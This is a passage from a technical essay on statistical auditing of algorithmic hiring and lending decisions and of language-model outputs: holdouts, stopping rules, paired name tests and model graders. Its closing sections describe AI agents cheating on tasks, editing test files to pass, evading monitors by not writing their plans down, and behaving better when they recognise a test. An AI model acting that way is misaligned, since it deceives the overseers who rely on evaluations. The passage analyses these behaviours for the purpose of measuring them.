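| 1 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.875 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 |

An ordinary confidence interval for a measured ratio of 0.875 runs from 0.82 to 0.93, which seems to rule out the true value of 0.80. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) treats the selective reporting of favourable results on one fairness measure as a multiple-comparisons problem and suggests adjusted intervals as one remedy. Dividing the 5% error rate among the 100 models widens the interval to 0.77–0.98, which includes 0.80.

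Developers usually test all their models on the same people, so the errors are not independent. If the test sample happens to contain unusually strong Black applicants, every model will look fairer, but this does not give any one model an advantage over the others. With a correlation of 0.75 between the models' errors, the best of 100 would appear to reach about 0.84 on average.

Nor are real models all equally discriminatory. Suppose the true ratios vary around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the measurement errors are again independent. The best of 100 will then appear to have a ratio of about 0.89, and its true ratio will average about 0.83. The search has achieved something, but only about a third of the apparent gain is real:

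real share of the gain = 0.02² / (0.02² + 0.03²) = 31%

### Testing the winner on fresh data

The standard safeguard is to divide the data into three parts. The developer trains models on one part, chooses among them on another, and uses the last part, the *holdout*, only to compare the chosen model with the baseline. Because the holdout contains different people, the chosen model's luck in the selection data does not carry over. If the developer tries another candidate after a disappointing holdout result, the holdout becomes part of the search and can no longer serve as an independent check.

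The firm should also check accuracy on the holdout data. If it keeps only versions that look as accurate as the baseline, some will have passed by luck, so the selected version's accuracy will also tend to fall on new data.

The comparison should focus on applicants who get different decisions from the two models. In this hypothetical holdout of 7,000 White and 3,000 Black applicants, the baseline passes 50% of White and 40% of Black applicants, and the alternative gives a different decision for 615 people.

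| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Passed only by the baseline | 205 | 90 |
| Passed only by the alternative | 170 | 150 |

The alternative passes 35 fewer White applicants and 60 more Black applicants, so its selection rates are 49.5% and 42%. The gap falls from 10 points to 7.5. If a group has n members, of whom the alternative alone passes a and the baseline alone passes b, the change in its selection rate is (a − b)/n, with a standard error of

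√[ a + b − (a − b)²/n ] / n

Combining the two groups gives a 95% interval of 1.4 to 3.6 points for the reduction in the gap.

The same formula works for accuracy if a and b are now the numbers of people that only the baseline or only the alternative gets right. If the baseline alone is right about 325 of the 615 and the alternative alone about 290, the alternative is 0.35 points less accurate, with an interval from 0.8 points worse to 0.1 points better. A firm that had agreed in advance to accept a loss of one point would have to count this model as an alternative. With a holdout a tenth as large, the interval would run from 1.9 points worse to 1.2 points better, and the interval for the change in the gap would include zero. The difference in accuracy would not be statistically significant with either holdout, but only the larger one rules out a loss of more than one point.

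A gain confirmed on the holdout can still disappear in use. The holdout represents applicants from one period, and the firm may later recruit elsewhere or change the cutoff. Laufer and colleagues worry that a search can become discrimination-hacking ("D-hacking"), producing a model that looks fair in testing but is no fairer in practice. A firm can guard against this by recording how many models it trained and when it first opened the holdout, then measuring the gap again after deployment.

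### When to stop searching

Hays and colleagues propose a stopping rule to answer the complaint about endless searches. The firm fixes a random training procedure in advance and runs it repeatedly, keeping only models that are accurate enough to deploy. It also sets a threshold γ, the cost of training one more model divided by the value of reducing the gap by one point. The firm may stop searching once it expects another model to reduce the smallest gap found so far by less than γ.

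That expected gain is the chance that the next model beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. On average, the next model after t models has a 1 in t + 1 chance of being the best yet. But the firm may have been unlucky so far, which would make improvement more likely than that. The rule therefore uses a higher figure:

p = 1 − [ (t − 1)/α + 1 ]^(−1/(t − 1))

With α set at 0.05, the true chance stays below p throughout the search with probability at least 95%. The proof uses Ville's inequality, which also limits false alarms in the betting test. The rule assumes the most optimistic case for the size of the improvement, in which the next better model has no gap. If the smallest gap so far is u, the firm stops when u × p falls below γ.

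| Models trained | Average chance that the next is better | Upper limit, p | Limit on the expected gain if the best gap is 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 44% | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 1% | 7.4% | 0.59 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.08 points |

A firm that makes stronger assumptions can stop searching sooner. For example, if it assumes that models become rarer as the gap shrinks towards zero, it can halve the limit on the expected gain.

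The threshold γ strongly affects how many models a firm must train. Suppose each model costs $100 to train. If the firm values a one-point reduction in the gap at $1,000, γ is 0.1 points, and with a best gap of 8 points it could stop after about 770 models. If it values the reduction at $100,000, it would have to train more than 100,000 models. The rule does not determine which value is right, but a court can use it to infer, from when a firm stopped, the most the firm could have valued a smaller gap.

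Measured gaps contain luck, so the rule needs a further assumption when test data are limited. As the search finds smaller measured gaps, luck must explain at least as much of the best result as before, so that true gains are no larger than measured ones. (The paper's printed formula reverses this inequality, but its verbal description and its proof require this direction.)

In the experiments, the true benefit of another model fell to a few hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten. The rule generally continued for tens of models longer than necessary, and even longer with logistic regression and with the mortgage data. With exact gaps, its guarantee almost never failed. With gaps measured on limited test data, the limit on the expected gain was too low at some point in 16% to 38% of searches on the employment data, well above the promised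 5%. Adding fairness penalties raised this to between 40% and 48%. The researchers attribute the failures to their artificial setup, which drew models from a finite pool of 5,000, and expect the assumption to hold in practice, though nobody has yet shown this.

The certificate also covers only the training procedure the firm chose. A firm that retrained one kind of model on one set of features could correctly conclude that more retraining was pointless and still miss a much better model with different features. The rule also does not cover adaptive searches, in which the developer uses earlier results to decide what to try next. It bounds the benefit of further searching but does not measure the selected model's true gap, which still requires a fresh holdout.

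### Showing that an alternative exists without building it

For claimants who cannot train a large model, Cen and colleagues propose estimating the frontier from small ones. The claimant needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the contested model's size and of how much data it learned from. The method then has three steps:

1. Train several small models with different fairness penalties, and plot their prediction loss against their disparity. The lowest points trace the frontier for small models.
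2. Fit a curve with seven constants to this frontier. The constants describe its shape and how it moves as models and datasets grow.
3. Put the contested model's size and data into the formula to predict the frontier for large models.

Suppose the curve implies that small models with a gap of 5 points can achieve a loss of 0.46, and that scaling up lowers the whole curve by 0.06. A large model with a gap of 5 points should then achieve a loss of 0.40. If the contested model has a gap of 12 points and a loss of 0.42, the claimant can argue, without training another model, that one with a smaller gap and a lower loss exists.

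The formula depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that applicants' other characteristics are independent of their group, and that group membership shifts the log odds of success by a constant amount. It also assumes that all models on the frontier fall short of the best possible predictions by the same amount, regardless of their disparity. The theory allows models to use group membership as an input, but an employer or lender may not be free to use it. It also defines disparity as a difference in average scores, but two groups with equal averages can have very different selection rates at a high cutoff.

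The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data, with 10,000 simulated people. They violated the theory's assumption by making group membership depend on the other characteristics, but a single set of constants still fitted the frontiers for several model sizes well. Seven models are enough in principle, but the experiments used 100 penalty settings with three runs each. Several sets of constants fitted about equally well, and their predictions could diverge when extrapolated to a much larger model.

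Cen and colleagues call the method conservative because real searches rarely find the best possible models, so the true frontier should be better than the estimated one. But they also suggest that a claimant might choose a curve that lies entirely below the observed points, which makes the contested model look further from the frontier. No court has accepted a predicted frontier as proof of an alternative, so for now a claimant may more realistically use one to support a request for the model and its data.

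### When outcomes are known only for the people selected

Comparing models' accuracy requires outcome data, but a lender does not know whether the people it refused would have repaid. Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, developed a test for when everyone's outcome is known. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* extends it to cases where many outcomes are missing. The null hypothesis is that no alternative exists. An alternative must be at least as accurate as the current model for each group, have no larger a gap between groups, and be strictly better in at least one of these respects.

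One version of the test assumes that outcomes are missing at random. Approved and refused applicants with the same recorded characteristics must be equally likely to repay, and every type of applicant must have had some chance of approval. Each known outcome can then stand in for some of the missing ones, so if the lender approved a quarter of a given type, each approved applicant of that type counts as four. In large samples, the test wrongly reports an alternative at most 5% of the time.

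These conditions can hold when loan officers sometimes disagree and the log records what they knew. If a model instead approves everyone above a cutoff and nobody below it, some types of applicant have no known outcomes, so the conditions do not hold.

The other version makes no assumption about why outcomes are missing. It treats the audited model's decision as correct wherever the outcome is unknown. Suppose the model would refuse all applicants of a certain type, and loan officers approved 60% of them, of whom 90% repaid. Even if all the others would have defaulted, 54% of the type would have repaid, so approving them all would be right more often than refusing them all. If the loan officers had approved only half, with the same repayment rate, at least 45% of the type would have repaid, and the data could not show which decision would be right more often.

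The paper proves that if an alternative beats the model under this most favourable treatment, a single alternative exists that is more accurate for both groups whatever the missing outcomes are. Only the gain in accuracy is guaranteed, and the gap may stay the same. The firm could give up some of the accuracy to shrink the gap, but perhaps only slightly. With a guaranteed gain of two points, it could randomly refuse 2% of the people the alternative would approve and still match the original's accuracy, but this would reduce a 10-point gap only to 9.8 points.

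This version works only for yes-or-no outcomes, and it counts a default and a missed good loan as equally bad. The researchers are still developing a significance test for it, and they have not yet applied either version to real decisions.

### The Upstart monitorship

The best-documented search at a real lender involved Upstart, an online company that uses machine learning to decide on consumer loans. The civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitored Upstart's lending model under an agreement with the company and two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

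The monitor looked for gaps in approvals and prices, inputs that acted as close stand-ins for race, and alternative models with smaller gaps. Relman Colfax (2024) found no close stand-ins but found lower approval rates for Black applicants. A model can produce a gap without a close stand-in by combining many inputs that are each weakly related to race. The monitor found no disparities in pricing, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024).

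By September 2022 the monitor had identified a probably viable alternative to Upstart's model, but Relman Colfax explains that Upstart had updated the model before the analysis was complete. The monitor therefore recommended applying its methods to the current model and future updates, and did not ask Upstart to adopt that alternative. A search that takes longer than the firm's update cycle will produce an alternative to a model that is no longer in use, so the search has to be part of each update.

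The monitor later proposed another alternative, which Upstart rejected because, in the words of the Student Borrower Protection Center, it would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". Upstart offered its own alternative, which it said could substantially reduce the approval gap, but the monitor did not validate that claim. The parties ended at an impasse, although Upstart had adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations.

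Much of the disagreement was about how close in performance an alternative has to be. Relman Colfax recalls in the final report that the monitor's third report had recommended allowing for uncertainty about how well any model will perform. On that approach, a small measured loss of accuracy need not disqualify an alternative, because the baseline might do no better in use. A lender can reply that even a small loss matters across many loans. If the monitor and Upstart had agreed at the outset on the largest acceptable loss, and on a holdout that neither had used, they would have had a way to decide on each side's proposal.

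Upstart called approval gaps for Black applicants an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequity, including in credit scores, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. That may well explain Upstart's gap, but it does not show whether another model could have narrowed it.

### Searching with inferred race

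For most consumer loans, a search for alternatives has to rely on inferred race. This is riskier than using inferred race to measure a single model's gap, because the search favours models whose gaps look smaller due to errors in the inferred labels.

Suppose a lender that serves the two areas in the neighbourhood table infers race from addresses alone. Its search finds an alternative that approves ten fewer White applicants in the richer area and ten more in the poorer one.

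| | Baseline | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved, richer area | 56 of 70 | 46 of 70 |
| Black applicants approved, richer area | 18 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| White applicants approved, poorer area | 15 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Black applicants approved, poorer area | 21 of 70 | 21 of 70 |
| Impact ratio by threshold estimator | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Impact ratio by weighted estimator | 0.76 | 0.88 |
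| True impact ratio | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The alternative approves no additional Black applicants, and the true ratio is unchanged. But both estimators show a large improvement, and the weighted ratio rises above the four-fifths threshold. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a search that rewards a higher measured ratio will favour any model that approves more people in mostly Black areas, whatever their race.

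A fresh holdout with the same inferred race will not reveal the problem, because the error comes from the labels and not from chance. The final comparison between the baseline and the selected model needs self-reported race, at least for a random sample of applicants whom the search did not use. It is most informative to ask applicants whom the two models treat differently, since only they can change the gap. In this example, asking the 20 people whose decisions changed would show that all of them were White.

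## Auditing language models and agents by their outcomes

Recruitment platforms increasingly use general-purpose language models to screen applicants. These models take free text and instructions in ordinary English, and may give different outputs for the same input. Anyone with access can query them thousands of times, so researchers have mostly audited them with paired tests, which change a name and compare the outputs.

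### Paired tests and logged decisions

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) compared outcomes and ran a paired test on the same applications in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. The impact ratios depended on the cutoff for selection. Black and Hispanic applicants were selected at higher rates than White applicants at a cutoff of 5, but at lower rates at a cutoff of 4. The rates were nearly equal at a cutoff of 3. The estimates were imprecise because there were so few applicants.

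For the paired test, the researchers made eight versions of each application, varying the name, pronouns and other signals of race and sex. Eight models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. But when the researchers removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the impact ratios hardly changed. Most of the difference in outcomes between real applicants therefore came from something else in their files.

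| | Paired test | Audit of logged decisions |
|---|---|---|
| What differs between the people compared | Only the signal the tester changes | Everything that differs between real applicants |
| What it can establish | That the signal changes the model's answer | That one group does worse in practice |
| What it can miss | Disparities that arise from work history, education or writing style | A penalty for the name that better qualifications offset |
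| What it depends on | The tester's choice of names, résumés and prompts | A complete log and reliable data on race |

Some systems contain nothing that a paired test could change. The Pymetrics games had no names, for example, so auditors had to use the logged decisions to find the disparities that remained after the company tried to remove them from each model.

An auditor can also combine the two approaches by rerunning a deployed model on logged applications. Bommasani and colleagues did this to see how each Pymetrics applicant would have fared at every position. Every applicant would have been recommended for at least one position, although many had not been recommended for any they actually applied to.

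Rerunning logged inputs with one detail changed is harder for conversations. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou et al., 2024), an OpenAI study of its own models, replayed only the first message of each chat under different user names. If the model's first answer changes, the user might have written a different second message, which the log does not contain. The same problem arises with an agent that takes 50 steps, because it faces different situations once two runs diverge. The auditor can still compare how the runs end, but needs many runs of each version of the input.

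### Why résumé studies disagree

Paired tests of language models have found advantages for White names, advantages for Black names, and no difference. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models that measure how closely a résumé matches a job description, in nine occupations. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. The 85.1% does not measure the size of the gap, which could be small in every one of those tests.

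The White names in those tests were about 5.5 times as common in written text as the Black names, a ratio chosen to reflect the sizes of the two populations. With equally common names, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%, so how common a name was apparently affected the results. Equally common names are better for isolating the effect of race, but the original set is closer to what real applicants would experience.

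An audit's result also depends on which model is tested. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to call back applicants for real job postings, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in name. GPT-3.5 gave the two names different answers in 1,396 pairs. It favoured the White name in 953 of these and the Black name in 443, a difference of 510, or 2.12% of all pairs. The 13 models released from 2024 onwards showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 percentage points in favour of Black names. Most of these newer models also favoured women.

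The researchers suggest that later training reversed the bias. That is plausible, but the panel contains only one model from 2023. Gaebler and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 favoured women and minority applicants, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, and they gave it different tasks. In one, the model rated a full application, and in the other it answered yes or no about a short profile.

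The direction of the measured disparity can even depend on what the tester asks about the same résumé. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire women and rated them as better qualified, yet recommended lower pay for them. An auditor who measured only callbacks would conclude that the models favour women.

Adding realistic detail to a prompt can also create a gap. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found little bias with simple prompts that told models not to discriminate. When they added a company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

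The most careful test of recent models found little evidence of disparities between groups. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 40,726 requests for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. In hiring, the estimated gap in shortlisting between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval excluded gaps larger than about half a point.

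Those results come from only 12 basic profiles in each domain, with short prompts and mostly with the models' reasoning turned off. They are good evidence that a name alone has little effect in a plain setting, but they do not rule out the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found with more detailed prompts.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in the rankings, an effect at least as large as any they measured for race. A tester who always listed the White candidate first could easily mistake this for racial bias. They nearly made a similar mistake when a change of wording seemed to lower the ratings of Black names by 0.32 points. The Black and White names in that comparison had been attached to different applications, and on the same applications the effect was 0.01 points.

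### What else a name signals

A name can suggest a person's class, age, religion and nationality as well as race and sex. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) asked a model what it inferred from their test names. It identified the intended race almost perfectly, but its guesses about social class also varied with that race. A difference in outcomes between two such sets of names could therefore be due to class. Age causes the same problem if one set of names was popular in the 1950s and the other in the 1990s.

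If a model marks down names it associates with poverty, and more Black applicants have such names, the effect on Black applicants is real whatever the mechanism. But a claim of disparate treatment needs evidence that race itself made the difference. A tester can look for that evidence by choosing names of each race that suggest a similar class and age, and by using many names so that no single name dominates the result.

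Adding other signals makes the test more realistic but harder to interpret. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (*Before a Human Reads the Name*, 2026) gave five mostly older models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Each version had a matching name, title and pronouns, plus a few descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The models estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. On 300 résumés, the researchers then varied the descriptions separately from the other signals. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions for the rest.

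Removing names from résumés does not remove every signal of race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership in a college's alumni network. Models treated graduates of historically Black colleges differently from graduates of mostly White ones, although a college may also signal prestige. A nameless résumé is also not a neutral baseline. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that adding any name lowered the ratings some models gave and raised the ratings others gave. A tester who compared only Black names with nameless résumés could therefore mistake the effect of having a name for an effect of race.

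### Random variation between answers

Because a language model's answers vary, two versions of a résumé can get different decisions even if the name has no effect. Suppose a model passes a certain résumé 10% of the time. Two identical requests will get different decisions 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). If the tester sends six versions, at least two answers will differ 47% of the time. A count of "flipped" decisions therefore needs a baseline from an identical request repeated as many times as there are versions.

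An earlier draft by Morla and colleagues compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two identical runs, and wrongly read the ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity. With normally distributed noise and no disparity, the expected ratio is 2.25. In the corrected analysis of 7,909 decisions by four models, the hiring effects that remained were small, and White male names had the lowest scores. Although the benchmark is meant for agents, each decision came from a single request, and no model carried out any action.

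Testers often ask the same question many times to average out this variation, but the answers are not independent. The usual correction divides the number of answers by the *design effect*

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of answers per résumé and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same résumé. With 50 résumés, 100 answers each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so 5,000 answers carry the information of about 460 independent ones. Even with unlimited answers about those 50 résumés, the total could never exceed 500. Spreading the 5,000 requests over 500 résumés would be worth about 2,600 independent answers at no extra cost in requests.

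*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to calculate standard errors for language model tests when responses are clustered, but many tests still don't account for clustering. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of how readily models flatter or agree with users, used 8,830 responses from only 350 prompts. Those responses carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, so the reported confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examined whom chatbots mention by name, the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones.

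The design effect above applies to a single rate, such as the share of answers that recommend an interview. In a paired test, each résumé is tested with both names, so differences in résumé quality cancel out. The design effect then depends on how much the effect of the name varies from one résumé to another. The simplest safe method is to calculate one average difference for each résumé and treat those differences as the data.

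Suppose a model screens each of 50 résumés 100 times under each of two names, passes the candidate about half the time, and favours one name by four percentage points on average. If the tester treats every answer as independent, the 95% interval runs from 2 to 6 points. But if the difference varies between résumés with a standard deviation of 15 points, the correct interval runs from −0.3 to 8.3 points, and the gap is no longer statistically significant. Gao and colleagues similarly grouped their results by job posting, but this changed little because each posting had only four pairs. Answers also cluster by name, so testing five names from one group on thousands of résumés still provides only five examples of how the model reacts to that group's names.

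### Using a model as the grader

Chatbots mostly write text rather than make decisions, so auditing them requires judging whether the text treats people differently. Eloundou and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to make this judgment. They generated answers to real users' prompts, once as if the user had a typically female name and once as if the name were typically male. They then used GPT-4o to assess whether giving each answer to a user with that name would reflect a harmful stereotype.

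Chance alone will produce some pairs that look stereotyped. If a model suggests education projects half the time and engineering projects the other half, whatever the user's name, a quarter of pairs will have education for the woman and engineering for the man, and another quarter will have the reverse. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, which gives zero in this example.

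The researchers also had to hide from the grader which name went with which answer. When they included the names, it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when they swapped the two names. With the names hidden, its ratings of gender stereotypes correlated at 0.86 with the average human rating. The correlation was 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White names and only 0.34 for Hispanic and White names, so the study's findings on race are less reliable than those on gender.

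Even a fairly accurate grader can badly distort the rate of a rare event. If θ is the true rate, q₁ the share of harmful answers the grader catches and q₀ the share of harmless answers it clears, the measured rate is

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Suppose 1% of answers are harmful, and the grader catches 90% of them and clears 98% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 2.9% of answers, nearly three times the true rate, and most of those flags will be wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the correction:

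θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This correction recovers the true 1% only if the auditor knows the grader's accuracy precisely. If the 98% comes from people checking the grader's decisions on 200 harmless answers, the real figure could plausibly be anywhere from 95% to 99.5%, and the corrected rate anywhere from zero to about 2.6%. For rare events, checking more of the grader's decisions by hand can be more useful than collecting more answers.

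If the grader's error rates are the same for both groups, they shrink the measured gap, as random mislabelling of race does, but unequal error rates can create a gap. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers to White users and 3% of those to Black users, the measured rates will differ by about one percentage point even when both groups received equally good answers. Hiding names from the grader helps, because *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that models labelled texts differently when only the name in them changed.

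Having the same grader rate an answer repeatedly adds little information because the grader usually repeats its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) calculated that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item provided as much information as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

### Averages over tasks and deployments

Eloundou and colleagues found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs for a random sample of chats. But when users asked for a story, the rate for GPT-3.5 was above 2%. Most chats leave little room for stereotypes, so they dilute the average. Like pooling jobs, averaging across tasks can also hide opposite effects if a model favours women in one task and men in another. The researchers examined 66 tasks separately, but these covered only about 30% of the prompts they classified.

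A single model may also serve thousands of companies, each with its own instructions and cutoff, and seemingly minor differences between these setups can affect outcomes. For example, ChatGPT could get a user's name from its memory of earlier chats or from a profile the user had written, and the rate of harmful stereotypes was about twice as high when the name came from memory.

Suppose 100 employers use the same model, each with its own prompt. The prompt produces no gap at 90 of them and a gap of ten percentage points at the other ten. The average gap is one point, but no employer has a gap of that size. An auditor who examines five employers at random has a 58% chance of finding no gap at any of them. A developer's test of the model on a standard prompt therefore cannot replace testing each employer's configuration, or at least each common type of prompt.

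### Judging other behaviour by outcomes

Developers also publish rates for other behaviour, such as how often a model cheats on a task, refuses a request or follows malicious instructions. Many of the same statistical problems affect these rates.

One pitfall is the choice of unit of analysis. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a developer's report in which a model answered each of 328 test prompts five times and failed on 4 of the prompts. The 95% interval for the share of prompts on which it failed is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual answers, and the report did not give the number of bad ones. If one bad answer was enough for a prompt to count as a failure, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 answers were bad, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%.

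Measuring rare events requires large samples. If a model never cheats in 300 independent tasks, its true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 10,000 incidents in a million similar tasks. A tester would need about 4,700 independent tasks per model to distinguish, with 80% power, a model that cheats 1% of the time from one that cheats 0.5% of the time. Small differences in a ranking of models by cheating rate may therefore be due to chance. A developer who picks the version that cheats least from many candidates also needs fresh tasks to confirm the result, as in a search for a less discriminatory model.

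Mislabelled outcomes are harder to deal with here, because an agent may cheat in ways designed to look like success. Detection can also vary between models. A monitor that checks written reasoning may catch more cheating in a model that writes down its plans, which could make that model appear worse than one that cheats more often without mentioning it.

A model that refuses 10% of requests in one product and 2% in another may be applying the same standard to different users, just as a lender may approve two groups at different rates because their qualifications differ. The model can err by refusing a harmless request or fulfilling a harmful one, and a single refusal rate measures neither error. Paired tests are useful because a tester can send the same request with a different user name, or change one detail that should make the request acceptable.

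Other parts of the hiring audit do not carry over to language models and agents. The four-fifths rule compares groups, but cheating is a problem even if it affects every group of users equally. A selection rate also gives each decision about the same weight, which is reasonable for job applicants, but one agent that deletes a company's records may do more harm than a thousand that skip a step in a report.

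The sample also differs. An employer's log covers the people who applied, while a developer has to invent most of the tasks in a safety test. Testers often choose tasks likely to elicit misbehavior, because ordinary ones would reveal too little. A 5% cheating rate on such tasks is useful for comparing models, but it does not estimate how often they cheat in ordinary work.

### When a model recognises the test

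A language model may be able to tell a test from real work, whereas a scoring model receives the same applicant file whether or not an auditor will later read the log. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models requests they had been given earlier and asked what each had been for. When a request contained one application under four different names, the models, answering in their own words, called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. This fell to 2% when the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality.

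The wording of the question strongly affected the models' answers. When models chose from a list of possible purposes, they picked "fairness test" for 70% of the hidden comparisons, but also for 74% of control requests with no comparison between groups. The list evidently suggested the answer, so a high recognition rate on a multiple-choice question is weak evidence on its own.

Recognition also does not prove that a model behaves differently. The models in the study ranked all four identical applications as equal every time, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the equal rankings need not be an attempt to appear fair. Ranking identical applications as equal is correct, and such a test does not measure how the model would treat candidates who differ.

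The possibility that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test weakens the evidence from tests, because running more tests does not remove the error. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests, and cheats in 0.1% of those and in 5% of the tasks it takes to be real. Its measured cheating rate will be about 0.6%, while its rate in actual use will be 5%.

Data from real use avoid this problem, and auditors of hiring software have relied on such data for years. Eloundou and colleagues partly did this by using prompts from real chats, which are less likely to look like tests because users wrote them for their own purposes. Logs of what agents did would be better. But data from real use lack correct labels, and checking a random sample is inefficient when misbehaviour is rare. If one task in 10,000 involves cheating, a sample of 1,000 will contain no cases about 90% of the time. An auditor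 can check suspicious tasks at a higher rate and then weight the results to account for each task's chance of selection, as long as every task had some chance.

Even a complete and correctly labelled log records what an agent did but not why. Two agents that change a test file to get a passing result leave the same record, even if one misread its instructions and the other was trying to deceive its users. The model's own explanation may not show why it acted either. Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions, and that reading their reasoning did not reveal the bias. They got closer to the cause by changing the models' internal representations of race and sex, which reduced the gaps between groups to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting they tried.

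Outcomes are also a poor guide to situations that have not yet arisen. If a company has only ever let an agent draft payments for a person to approve, even a million drafts without an error are little evidence of what the agent would do if it had the authority to send payments itself.
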